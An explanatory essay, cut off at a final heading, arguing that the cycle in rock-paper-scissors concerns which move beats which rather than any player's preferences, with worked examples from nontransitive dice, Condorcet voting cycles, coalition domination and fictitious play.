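# Cycles among strategies and cycles in preferences: why rock-paper-scissors is not evidence of incoherent agents

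## What it is to beat an opponent and what it is to prefer an option

Rock-paper-scissors is a hand game, usually for two people, in which both players form one of three shapes at the same moment. Scissors beat paper, paper beats rock, rock beats scissors, and two like shapes draw, so no shape is the strongest. This circular pattern has made the game a stock example in mathematics and biology. It is also used in decision theory, the study of how an agent (anything that makes choices) should choose given what it wants and believes. Decision theorists ordinarily hold that a rational agent's preferences are not circular, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A. One reason they give is the money pump, a series of trades that brings an agent with circular preferences back to its starting point with less money. Rock-paper-scissors is not a counterexample to this requirement,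 though it looks like one to many people who are new to the idea. The circle in the game concerns which shape beats which, not which option an agent prefers. This difference also matters in AI safety, where some writers expect adversaries to push AI systems toward preferences without circles.

### Relations and cycles

In logic, a relation holds or fails to hold between things taken in a certain order. "Taller than" and "mother of" are relations between people. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds from A to B and from B to C, it also holds from A to C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "mother of" is not, since the mother of someone's mother is that person's grandmother.

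A relation has a cycle when it holds from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. If nothing can bear the relation to itself, a single cycle shows that it is not transitive. If it were transitive, the first two steps would mean that it held from A to C. Since it also holds from C to A, it would then hold from A to itself. "Taller than" has no cycles because it is transitive and nothing is taller than itself. A relation can also fail to be transitive without having any cycles, as "mother of" does.

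Whether a cycle is a sign of a problem depends on the relation. Three people at a round table form a cycle under "sits immediately to the left of", and this doesn't show that any of them is confused.

### Reading "beats" off the payoff table

Game theorists describe a game by listing each player's strategies and the payoffs from every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. In a single round of rock-paper-scissors, the simplest strategies are the three moves, and a mixed strategy chooses among them with set probabilities. Nachbar's lecture notes, *Game Theory Basics I* (2023), use the standard payoffs of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Player 1's payoffs are as follows.

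| Player 1 plays | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Player 2 receives the same numbers with the sign reversed, so the two payoffs always add up to zero.

One move beats another if the number in its row, under the other's column, is positive. The table's three positive entries are for paper against rock, scissors against paper, and rock against scissors, so "beats" has a cycle in this game and is not transitive. In games that involve chance, one strategy beats another if it wins more often than not when the two meet.

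Nachbar obtains the numbers in two stages. First, the rules of the game assign an outcome to each pair of moves: player 1 wins, player 2 wins, or they tie. Second, each player ranks those outcomes. Nachbar assumes that the players care only about who wins, not which moves they make, and that both prefer winning to tying and tying to losing. Any numbers in that order express the ranking. He picks 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss for convenience, and remarks that −9, −10 and −100 would do as well, as long as outcomes are certain.

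According to Nachbar, all of standard game theory implicitly makes the substantive assumption that a player's ranking of outcomes is transitive. The textbook player of rock-paper-scissors ranks winning highest and losing lowest. The cycle comes from the rules, under which paper beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, and not from the players' preferences. Since the standard payoff table already assumes that both players have transitive preferences, it can hardly be used as evidence that they don't.

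One strategy can also beat another without anyone having preferences. In some biological applications, as Nachbar mentions, the strategies are alternative versions of a gene and the payoffs are expected numbers of offspring. A table of these payoffs could contain the same cycle.

### Preferences and utility functions

A preference always belongs to somebody. The entry *Preferences* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it the form "Agent A prefers X to Y" and describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, which sets it apart from matters of fact. That paper beats rock is a matter of fact about a game. That Maria would rather play paper than rock is a fact about Maria, and it shows in what she would choose or pay for. (Some economists hold that preference simply is a disposition to choose. Most philosophers take it to be a judgment that explains the choice. The difference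 between "beats" and "prefers" survives on either view.)

Either relation can change while the other stays the same. If players reversed the rules so that rock beat paper, they would change the "beats" relation without changing what anybody wanted. A father who wants his small daughter to win may hope to throw rock against her paper, but paper still beats rock. Nachbar recalls an episode of *The Simpsons* in which Bart persistently plays rock against his sister Lisa, who plays paper and wins. Bart's choices suggest that he prefers rock to paper, which is a poor preference for someone who wants to win, but his preference does not affect which throw beats which.

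Decision theorists often describe preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each option so that one option has a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the agent's preferences are transitive and complete, meaning that the agent can compare any two options. A cycle of preferences among A, B and C makes such a function impossible, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

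John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern game theory in the 1940s, extended this to options that involve chance. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and it has four axioms:

- completeness;
- transitivity;
- continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B;
- independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when the agent faces both with the same chance of being replaced by some third thing.

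An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose probability-weighted average, the expected utility, ranks the lotteries as the agent does. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. In the encyclopedia's example, someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. Coherent preferences are those that satisfy the axioms, which rule out cycles.

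### The argument from the game to the player

With these terms in hand, the supposed counterexample can be set out in three steps.

1. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors.
2. Someone who wants to win prefers a move that beats another to the move it beats. So this player prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors.
3. Therefore the player has cyclic preferences.

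Some people infer from the cycle in rock-paper-scissors that rationality cannot require transitive preferences, since wanting to win the game is not irrational. Others could infer with equal justification that ordinary players are incoherent.

The first step only restates the rules, and the conclusion follows if the player really has the three preferences listed. The second step needs testing. It derives a ranking of moves from the player's wish to win and the fact that one move would beat the other if they met. But a player who chooses paper over rock will face whatever the opponent has chosen, which need not be rock.

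### The slip in the wild

At least one person has made this argument. It came up in February 2011 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, in the comments on *Value Stability and Aggregation* (jimrandomh, 2011), a post about how to assemble an AI system's utility function from parts without letting one faulty part ruin the whole. A user called endoself defended the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Another, jacob_cannell, thought them far too simple for human values, and endoself challenged him to name three things over which preference is not transitive. jacob_cannell's first example was paper, rock and scissors, which he wrote as "A>B>C>A".

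A third user, Sniffnoy, answered that this had nothing to do with intransitive preferences. Paper beats rock, but a player has no reason to prefer paper to rock without some idea of what the opponent is likely to throw. jacob_cannell then considered a narrower case in which both players have only two moves. If only paper and rock are available, he wrote, paper is always better, and one move is likewise always better in each of the other two pairs.

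He was right about each pair. In the game with only rock and paper, paper earns 1 against rock where rock would earn 0, and it earns 0 against paper where rock would earn −1, so paper is better by one point whatever the opponent does. Sniffnoy replied that this is a different game from rock-paper-scissors, and that a preference in the small game is not a preference in the large one. The three small games also offer six options between them, and "paper" refers to two of these: a move that cannot lose in the game with rock, and a move that cannot win in the game with scissors. The player has three separate preferences, one within each game. They form a cycle only if the two papers are treated as a single option, although their payoffs differ.

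In the same thread, endoself also noted that a player in the full game can rank the three replies without a cycle, given any particular mix of moves by the opponent. If the opponent plays all three moves equally often, the replies are equally good. As endoself rightly said, it is a "level confusion" to equate "would beat rock in a game" with "is a better choice than rock", because the facts about which moves win are separate from the choice a player makes based on them.

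The thread also contains more promising examples that, unlike the rules of rock-paper-scissors, involve someone who ranks things. jacob_cannell, who also offered the hand game, described a person who ranks fishing above dancing and dancing above reading when all three are available, but picks reading over fishing when those are the only two options. An anonymous commenter invented a raven-god who prefers ravens to obsidian, obsidian to dead flesh, and dead flesh to ravens, depending on which of its three aspects is dominant. These examples also drew objections. endoself, for instance, thought that the god's aspect belonged in the description of what it prefers.

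An older version of Wikipedia's *Nontransitive game* made the same mistake. It defined a nontransitive game as one whose strategies produce "loops" of preferences, and described one strategy as "preferred over" another without saying who preferred it. Editors have since rewritten the definition to require a cycle in the pairwise competitions between strategies. The new wording is better because a reader of the old one could reasonably have taken the game as an example of the cyclic preferences that the money-pump argument rules out.

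Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, wrote that the rules of rock-paper-scissors specify "intransitive preferences". Klimenko, an engineer who wanted one vocabulary for economics, ecology and thermodynamics, used "preferred" broadly. He counted B as preferred to A if B has some advantage over A, which in a competition means that B wins. By that definition his sentence means that "beats" has a cycle, which is true, though out of context it looks like the same mistake. He also shows that the elements always fall into a transitive order when they are compared with a fixed reference group, such as a given opponent's mix of moves.

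It is easy to slip back into using such a broad term in its ordinary sense. A few lines later, Klimenko has a player choose between two moves while "the remaining option" goes to the opponent, and says that the player would obviously prefer paper to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors. Here "prefer" describes a player's choices. The player would have these preferences if the opponent had to take whichever of the two moves the player rejected. If the opponent got the third move instead, the player would prefer rock to paper, because the opponent would have scissors. Under either reading, the example depends on a rule that ties the opponent's move to the pair offered, and ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no such rule.

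The psychologist Poddiakov's essay *Are mathematicians, physicists and biologists irrational?* makes a similar slide from beating to preferring. It discusses sets of dice that beat one another in a circle, meaning that each die more often rolls a higher number than the next. Poddiakov quotes several authors who consider intransitive preferences irrational, then imagines an open letter scolding mathematicians for violating the transitivity axiom by studying such dice. He means the letter as a joke at the expense of decision theorists, but its accusation fails for a simpler reason than the one he gives, which is that people can study a relation that has a cycle without having cyclic preferences. His more serious argument concerns people who bet on the dice, and who therefore do make choices. However, he takes his statement of the axiom from a passage of von Neumann and Morgenstern that uses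 the verb "dominates" rather than "beats" or "prefers".

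## The different meanings of dominance, and which of them can cycle

The verb "dominates" has several technical meanings. Game theorists use it to compare two strategies, and statisticians use it to compare two random quantities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also used it to compare two ways of sharing money. Some of these relations are transitive and others can cycle, so a writer who slides from one to another can make it look as though rational choice itself runs in a circle. Six relations that people describe with this verb, or with near-synonyms such as "beats" and "is superior to", are easy to confuse:

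| Relation | It holds from A to B when | Can it cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic dominance | A does at least as well as B against every possible opponent, and better against some | No |
| First-order stochastic dominance | for every amount, A is at least as likely as B to pay that much or more, and for some amount likelier | No |
| Head-to-head winning | A wins, or wins more often than not, when played against B | Yes |
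| Probabilistic prevalence | A turns out larger than B with probability above one half | Yes |
| Majority preference | more than half of the voters rank A above B | Yes |
| Domination among divisions of money | some group of people all get more under A than under B, and can enforce A | Yes |

### Strategic dominance

In a payoff table, one strategy dominates another if its payoff is at least as high in every column and higher in at least one. Whether one strategy beats another depends on only a single entry.

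The proof that strategic dominance is transitive takes two lines. Suppose that A dominates B and B dominates C.

1. Against every opposing strategy, A earns at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, so A earns at least as much as C.
2. Against some opposing strategy A earns more than B, and there it also earns more than C.

So A dominates C. Since no strategy earns more than itself, dominance can't have a cycle either.

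In *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies*, Gurvich drops the requirement that A do better somewhere, and remarks that domination is obviously transitive. Under his definition, two strategies with identical payoffs dominate each other, so a chain can return to its start, but only if every strategy in it gives the player the same payoffs.

Transitivity matters here because game theorists often simplify a game by deleting dominated strategies one at a time. Suppose they delete B because A dominates it, and later delete A because D dominates it. By transitivity, D is also at least as good as B against every strategy the opponent has left, so they lose nothing by deleting B. Gurvich uses this argument to show that every deleted strategy has a surviving one that is at least as good. He also shows that the order of deletion makes no real difference to the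 remaining game, provided that outcomes equally good for one player are equally good for all.

"Beats" would be useless for deciding which strategies to delete, because the result depends on which one is deleted first. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who deletes scissors because rock beats it, and then rock because paper beats it, is left with paper. Deleting rock first leaves scissors, and deleting paper first leaves rock.

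No move in rock-paper-scissors is dominated, because each is the only best reply to some move. Rock earns 1 against scissors, and every other strategy, pure or mixed, earns less on average. Likewise, paper is the only best reply to rock, and scissors is the only best reply to paper. The game is therefore the standard example of a cycle in "beats" even though no move strategically dominates another.

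### First-order stochastic dominance

When payoffs depend on chance, option A has first-order stochastic dominance over option B if, for every amount, A is at least as likely as B to pay that much or more, and for some amount A is more likely to do so. For instance, a ticket with a 1/2 chance of paying 10 dominates a ticket with a 1/3 chance of paying 10 if both otherwise pay nothing.

This relation is transitive for the same reason that strategic dominance is, with amounts of money in place of opposing strategies. For each amount, A's chance of reaching it is at least B's, and B's is at least C's, so A's is at least C's. Anyone who satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and always prefers more money to less will prefer the dominant option.

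However, stochastic dominance leaves many pairs unranked. Compare a certain payment of 3 with a ticket that pays 4 with probability 2/3 and 1 otherwise. The certain payment is more likely to yield at least 3, while the ticket is more likely to yield at least 4, so neither dominates the other. A natural way to rank such pairs is to ask which option will probably pay more, and this is the comparison that can cycle.

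### Three portfolios that beat one another in a circle

Suppose that three portfolios pay out independently, so that the result of one gives no information about the others.

| Portfolio | Pays |
|---|---|
| A | 4 with probability 2/3, otherwise 1 |
| B | 3 for certain |
| C | 5 with probability 1/3, otherwise 2 |

A pays more than B whenever A pays 4, which has probability 2/3. B pays more than C whenever C pays 2, which also has probability 2/3. C pays more than A whenever C pays 5, which is more than A ever pays and has probability 1/3. C also pays more when it pays 2 and A pays 1, which has probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. The total probability that C pays more than A is therefore 3/9 + 2/9 = 5/9.

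So A probably pays more than B, B probably pays more than C, and C probably pays more than A. This relation is called probabilistic prevalence, and here it has a cycle.

The expected payments show no such pattern:

- A: 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 1 = 3
- B: 3
- C: 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 2 = 3

Someone who values only expected money is indifferent among the three. Other attitudes to risk give a ranking, but not a circular one. If a cautious investor's utility is the square root of the amount received, the expected utilities are about 1.73 for B, 1.69 for C and 1.67 for A, so this investor prefers B to C and C to A. No utility function could produce a circular ranking, since it gives each portfolio a single number. (What a broker should choose for a client who minds only which of two portfolios pays more is a different question.)

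The portfolios could equally be dice, with A's faces numbered 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, for example. The statistician Bradley Efron devised the best-known set of nontransitive dice, which Martin Gardner popularised in *Scientific American* in 1970. *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020) gives the faces as follows, and the averages are easy to calculate from them.

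| Die | Faces | Average roll |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2.67 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 | 3.33 |
| D | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |

Die B beats die A, C beats B, D beats C and A beats D, each with probability 2/3. Someone who is paid a dollar per point rolled and wants the highest average payout would choose C, even though D beats C two times out of three. A has the lowest average and still beats D two times out of three, so a die with a higher average isn't always more likely to win head to head.

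Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła published the underlying paradox in 1959, and mathematicians are still finding new versions of it. *Local fluctuations, majorization, and nontransitivity in cube tilings of ℤᵈ* (2026) constructs three random scores from geometric patterns in four dimensions. All three have the same expected value, 81/16, but each beats the next in a circle, with probabilities 132/256, 131/256 and 129/256. The paper also distinguishes two senses of "beats", winning more often than losing and winning more than half the time, which can differ when draws are possible. In a three-dimensional example, the winning probabilities around the circle are 27/64, 28/64 and 29/64, and each score beats the next only in the first sense. Only the four-dimensional example satisfies the second, stricter definition of probabilistic prevalence.

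A similar cycle can occur in medicine. Researchers sometimes compare two treatments by a win ratio. They pair every patient on the first treatment with every patient on the second, then divide the number of pairs in which the first patient lived longer by the number in which the second did. Without ties, a ratio above 1 means a random patient on the first treatment is more likely than not to outlive a random patient on the second. Demler and Demler (2023), in *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio*, calculated the ratios for time to death in a trial with 25,371 participants and four randomised groups. Group A beat B, B beat C, C beat D, and D beat A.

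Those margins were very weak, so the loop in this trial could easily be due to chance. But Demler and Demler also show that the underlying distributions of survival times can form a loop, which a larger trial would not remove. Comparing the groups by average survival time could never produce a loop.

### How strong the cycle can be

The portfolios' weakest link has a probability of 5/9, or about 56%. For three independent quantities, the weakest link can never exceed about 61.8%.

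This limit follows from a condition that Trybuła (1961) worked out in *On the paradox of three random variables*. Let x be the smallest of the three winning probabilities and let y and z be the others, all of them above one half. In the simplified form given by Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, three independent quantities that never tie can have these probabilities if and only if

x + yz ≤ 1.

Since y and z are at least as large as x, this means x + x² ≤ 1. Solving for x gives a maximum of (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The portfolios satisfy the condition with equality (5/9 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 1), so none of their three probabilities could rise without another falling.

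The portfolios reach the limit with a small change to their probabilities. The five payments stay the same, but A now pays 4 with probability 0.618, and C pays 2 with probability 0.618. Then A beats B with probability 0.618, and B beats C with the same probability. A beats C only when A pays 4 and C pays 2, which has probability 0.618 × 0.618, or 0.382. C beats A the rest of the time, so it also wins with probability 0.618.

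The expected payments are now unequal, at about 2.85 for A, 3 for B and 3.15 for C. Someone who values only expected money prefers C to B and B to A, even though A will probably pay more than B, and B more than C.

Longer cycles can be stronger. With n independent quantities, the highest possible value for the weakest link is

1 − 1 / (4 cos²(π/(n + 2))).

When four independent random quantities form a cycle, the highest probability with which every one can beat the next is 2/3, so Efron's dice can't be improved on. This maximum is about 0.732 for ten quantities, and it approaches 3/4 as the cycle grows.

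Many familiar quantities can't form such a cycle. Demler and Demler prove this for independent quantities with symmetric probability densities, such as normal distributions. Of any two, the one with the higher midpoint is more likely to be larger, so every comparison follows the order of the midpoints. Even among quantities that can form cycles, if A beats B and B beats C, each with a probability of at least 0.707, then C can't beat A more than half the time.

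Vuksanovic and Hildebrand also examined how large the set of possible cycles is. If three probabilities are picked at random between 0 and 1, there is only about a 1.1% chance that all three are above one half and that independent quantities could produce them. This figure describes triples of numbers and doesn't measure how often cycles occur among real investments or treatments.

### Majorities of voters

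The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher, described the equivalent pattern in voting in the eighteenth century. Three voters rank three candidates:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. A different majority holds each of these preferences.

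Majority preference is a relation computed from many people's rankings, not the preference of a single person. It can cycle even when each voter's ranking is transitive. In the 2021 election for Ward 2 of the Minneapolis city council, majorities preferred Yusra Arab to Cam Gordon, Gordon to Robin Wonsley, and Wonsley to Arab. Such cycles are rare in large elections.

*Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) explains how a set of dice corresponds exactly to an election. Each die is a candidate, and each possible roll of all the dice together is a voter who ranks the dice from the highest number to the lowest. The three portfolios become an election with nine voters, since every probability involved is a multiple of 1/9.

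| A, B and C pay | Ranking by payment | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 | A, B, C | 4 |
| 4, 3, 5 | C, A, B | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | B, C, A | 2 |
| 1, 3, 5 | C, B, A | 1 |

Six of the nine voters rank A above B, six rank B above C, and five rank C above A, which gives the same probabilities as before: 2/3, 2/3 and 5/9. The three payments in each row are numbers, so their order is transitive. The cycle appears only when we compare the options in pairs and count the rows in which one pays more than the other.

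Condorcet's three voters produce a stronger cycle than any three independent portfolios could, since each of their majorities is 2/3. *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox* (Usiskin, 1964) treats both independent and dependent quantities. If the quantities may depend on one another, the weakest link in a cycle of n can be as high as (n − 1)/n, which is 2/3 for three. It can't be higher, because each voter's ranking agrees with at most n − 1 of the n links, so the average support for a link is at most (n − 1)/n, and the weakest link can't exceed the average. Charikar and colleagues point out that with enough candidates, almost all the voters may prefer someone else to whoever wins.

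Dependence also allows a more striking example involving money. Suppose next year's economy will be good, fair or poor, each with probability 1/3, and three funds pay as follows.

| Fund | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A pays more than B in two of the three cases, B more than C in two, and C more than A in two. But each fund pays 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so an investor who cares only about the amount received has no reason to prefer one to another, whatever their attitude to risk.

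### Domination among divisions of the proceeds

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) requires an individual's preferences to be transitive, which it calls a "plausible and generally accepted property". Section 4.4 considers games in which people can form alliances, and compares the ways the participants might divide the proceeds. Division A dominates division B if there is a group of participants who can together enforce A and who each prefer their own share under A. Von Neumann and Morgenstern observe that this relation, unlike individual preference, is not transitive, because the group that enforces A over B need not be the group that enforces B over a third division, C.

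A simple example has three people who may divide 100 dollars by majority vote, so that any two of them can decide where all the money goes. Consider three proposals:

| Proposal | Ann | Bob | Cath |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Z | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Bob and Cath both get more from Y than from X, so Y dominates X. Ann and Cath both get more from Z than from Y, so Z dominates Y. Ann and Bob both get more from X than from Z, so X dominates Z.

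Ann, Bob and Cath only want more money. Ann ranks the proposals X, Z, Y, Bob ranks them Y, X, Z, and Cath ranks them Z, Y, X. No other proposal would end the cycle, because under any division some pair of people receives less than 100 dollars between them, and those two can vote for a division that gives both of them more.

TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 23* (2010), from a course that covers cooperative games, make the same distinction. They note that domination can cycle and that "for individual decision-making we wouldn't like this", but that domination concerns the decisions of groups. Von Neumann and Morgenstern can consistently require each person's preferences to be transitive while denying that domination is transitive, because the two are different relations. The individual preferences in the example are all transitive.

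### Why these relations cycle

In each of these cycles, the voters, circumstances or groups that determine the result change with each comparison. Transitivity requires something to carry over from one comparison to the next, and majorities don't guarantee this.

Suppose two thirds of voters prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C. The two majorities must overlap, and everyone in the overlap prefers A to C. But the overlap may contain only one third of the voters, as it does in Condorcet's example, where only voter 1 belongs to both majorities. The other two voters can then form a majority for C over A. If both majorities were larger than three quarters, the overlap would be more than half of the electorate, so a majority would prefer A to C.

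Strategic dominance avoids this problem because it requires one strategy to do at least as well as another against every opposing strategy. If A does at least as well as B against each opposing strategy, and B does at least as well as C, then A does at least as well as C against each of them. The same reasoning applies to first-order stochastic dominance, which compares the probability of receiving at least each amount of money. Ranking options by expected value also avoids the problem, even though the higher-ranked option may do worse in some circumstances, because it combines all the circumstances into one number for each option and compares those numbers.

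Poddiakov's *Intransitive Machines* (2018) builds the pattern into physical objects. It starts from the observation that "longer than" is transitive among sticks, but "longer more often than" may not be transitive among sets of sticks. It then describes three shafts, each with a large gear and a small gear in two of three positions.

| Shaft | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
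| A | large | small | none |
| B | none | large | small |
| C | small | none | large |

Two shafts placed side by side mesh only at positions where both have a gear. A and B mesh at position 2, where A has the smaller gear and so spins faster than B. B and C mesh at position 3, where B has the smaller gear and spins faster than C. C and A mesh at position 1, where C has the smaller gear and spins faster than A. The parts are rigid and no chance is involved, but each comparison depends on a different pair of gears. If all three shafts are joined at once, they jam.

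Poddiakov also attaches equal weights to such shafts so that A's weight lifts B's, B's lifts C's, and C's lifts A's. This would not make a perpetual motion machine, though people often ask him whether it would. In each pair the falling weight drops further than the other one rises, so every contest uses up some of the system's energy. Although the order of which weight lifts which is circular, the system doesn't return to where it started, and all the weights eventually reach the floor.

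In rock-paper-scissors, each opposing move gives a ranking of the player's moves by payoff, like a voter's ranking of candidates. The ranking is paper, rock, scissors against rock; scissors, paper, rock against paper; and rock, scissors, paper against scissors. These rankings form a Condorcet cycle because paper ranks above rock in two of the three, rock above scissors in two, and scissors above paper in two. Each ranking is transitive, and a player faces only one opposing move in any round.

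## What a rock-paper-scissors player prefers

Rock-paper-scissors players usually have to choose a move based on a belief about how probable each of the opponent's moves is. A short calculation shows how a player who wants to win would rank the three moves given any such belief, and why the ranking never has a cycle.

### From a belief to a ranking

Let r, p and s be the probabilities that the opponent will throw rock, paper and scissors, so that r + p + s = 1. As before, a win is worth 1 to the player, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Rock wins if the opponent throws scissors and loses if the opponent throws paper, so its expected payoff is s × 1 + p × (−1) + r × 0, or s − p. The other two work the same way:

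- rock: s − p
- paper: r − s
- scissors: p − r

Each move gets a single number, so the ranking is transitive.

Suppose the player thinks the opponent will throw rock with probability 40% and the other two with probability 30% each. Then paper has an expected payoff of 0.1, rock 0 and scissors −0.1. The player prefers paper to rock, rock to scissors, and paper to scissors. Scissors beats paper, but it ranks last here because the opponent is most likely to throw rock.

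The same formulas show when a player who wants to win prefers a move to the one it beats. Paper is better than rock if r − s > s − p, which rearranges to r + p > 2s. Since r + p = 1 − s, this is true exactly when s is below 1/3.

| The player prefers | exactly when |
|---|---|
| paper to rock | s < 1/3 |
| scissors to paper | r < 1/3 |
| rock to scissors | p < 1/3 |

The argument that ordinary players have cyclic preferences needs all three preferences at once. That would require three probabilities that add up to 1 but are all below 1/3, which is impossible. A cycle in the other direction would require all three to be above 1/3, which is also impossible. So the argument's second step, that a player who wants to win prefers each move to the one it beats, can be true of two of the pairs but not all three.

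If r, p and s are all 1/3, every move has an expected payoff of 0, so the player is indifferent among them. This case most resembles a cycle because no move is best, but someone with cyclic preferences would always prefer a different move to the one they had.

The best reply is easy to misjudge without doing the sums. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of how machines learn from rewards, recommends playing paper more often against an opponent who has thrown rock 60% of the time. This is good advice if the other 40% is evenly split, since paper then earns 0.4, rock 0 and scissors −0.4. The player should then throw paper every time, unless the opponent is likely to notice. But if the other 40% is all scissors, rock earns 0.4 and paper only 0.2.

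The ranking also depends on how much the player minds a draw. Suppose the player believes the opponent will play rock with probability 50%, paper 20% and scissors 30%. With the usual payoffs, paper is best at 0.2 and rock is second at 0.1. If a win is instead worth 1.1, a draw 1 and a loss 0, so that drawing is nearly as good as winning, the expected payoffs are 0.83 for rock, 0.75 for paper and 0.52 for scissors. The player now prefers rock to paper and paper to scissors, and this ranking is still transitive.

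### Any finite game and any belief

The same reasoning applies to any game with a finite number of strategies. For each strategy, a player can take its row of the payoff table, multiply each payoff by the probability of its column, and add up the results. If there are several opponents, each column is a combination of moves they might make. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) defines a best reply in this way, as a row whose total is at least as large as any other's. Every row has one total, so the totals rank the strategies transitively and at least one strategy is a best reply. The calculation doesn't rank strategies by which beats which, so a cycle in "beats" can't make the ranking cyclic.

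Even an opponent who could read minds would not make the player's preferences cyclic. Such an opponent would always make the winning throw, so rock, paper and scissors would each earn −1 and the player would be indifferent among them.

The proof needs each strategy's number to stay the same whatever the player compares it with. This condition fails if the opponent has to take whichever option the player rejects, as in Klimenko's example, but it holds in ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

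### What a player's moves reveal

A player may throw rock, paper and scissors in successive rounds. On the economists' view that choices define preferences, the player might seem to prefer paper to rock and then scissors to paper.

Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, argues that the moves people make in a game cannot define their payoffs in that game. One of his reasons is that players never choose among all the outcomes. In rock-paper-scissors, the player picks a row of the table and the opponent picks the column, so the player never chooses directly between winning and drawing.

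Lehtinen mainly criticises the game theorist Ken Binmore, who would find out a player's payoffs by asking what she would do if she already knew her opponent's move. Lehtinen objects that a player who knows this is no longer in the same game. The dispute makes no difference for rock-paper-scissors, because a player who knows her opponent's move always chooses to win rather than draw or lose, even though the winning move is different for each of the opponent's three moves.

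### How best replies go round

When people play repeatedly, the best reply does move in a circle. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009), in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, describe the simplest case, in which each player expects the opponent to repeat the last move. If both start with rock, both throw paper next, then scissors, then rock again, and so on forever. Each player has a transitive ranking of the three moves before every round, and that ranking changes after the round because the player now expects a different move from the opponent.

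Most models of learning give players a longer memory. In fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown introduced in 1951, each player counts the opponent's past moves, treats the proportions as probabilities for the next round, and plays a best reply. The play is "fictitious" because each player acts as if the other were following a fixed strategy, although both are adapting.

In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, Wang (2025) works out how two rock-paper-scissors players behave if both break ties by choosing rock before paper and paper before scissors. They throw rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on, with each run two rounds longer than the one before. The table shows when they switch. A move's score is the total it would have earned against all the opponent's throws so far. Dividing that score by the number of rounds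 gives the move's expected payoff.

| After round | Opponent's rocks, papers, scissors | Score of rock | Score of paper | Score of scissors | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | paper |
| 4 | 1, 3, 0 | −3 | 1 | 2 | scissors |
| 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 2 | −4 | 2 | rock (by the tie rule) |
| 16 | 8, 3, 5 | 2 | 3 | −5 | paper |
| 25 | 8, 12, 5 | −7 | 3 | 4 | scissors |

The last column goes round in a circle, but the scores in each row are three numbers, so they give a ranking without a cycle. (Since both players follow the same rule, they always throw the same thing and draw every round.)

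The players' beliefs settle down even though their moves keep changing. After 900 rounds, each has thrown 280 rocks, 300 papers and 320 scissors, and the expected payoffs are only 0.022 for rock and scissors and −0.044 for paper. The proportions approach one third each, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in every zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the proportions in fictitious play converge to the set of equilibria. But Moon shows that in some games with many equilibria, they can't settle at a single one.

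If the payoffs don't sum to zero, beliefs may go on circling too. Lloyd Shapley found the first game in which this happens in 1964. Benaïm and colleagues give a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1 and a loss costs 2 or 3, depending on the moves. Under fictitious play, beliefs in this game approach a triangle and keep travelling around it. The expected payoffs at its corners are easy to work out from their table:

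| Belief in rock, paper, scissors | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/10, 1/10, 3/10 | 0 | 0 | −1.70 |
| 2/9, 6/9, 1/9 | −1.89 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/13, 3/13, 9/13 | 0 | −1.31 | 0 |

At each corner the player is about to switch, so the old best reply and the new one are tied, and the remaining move is much worse. Along each side, only one move is the best reply. A player can therefore go around this triangle for as long as the game lasts without ever having a cyclic preference.

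### A cycle in the laboratory

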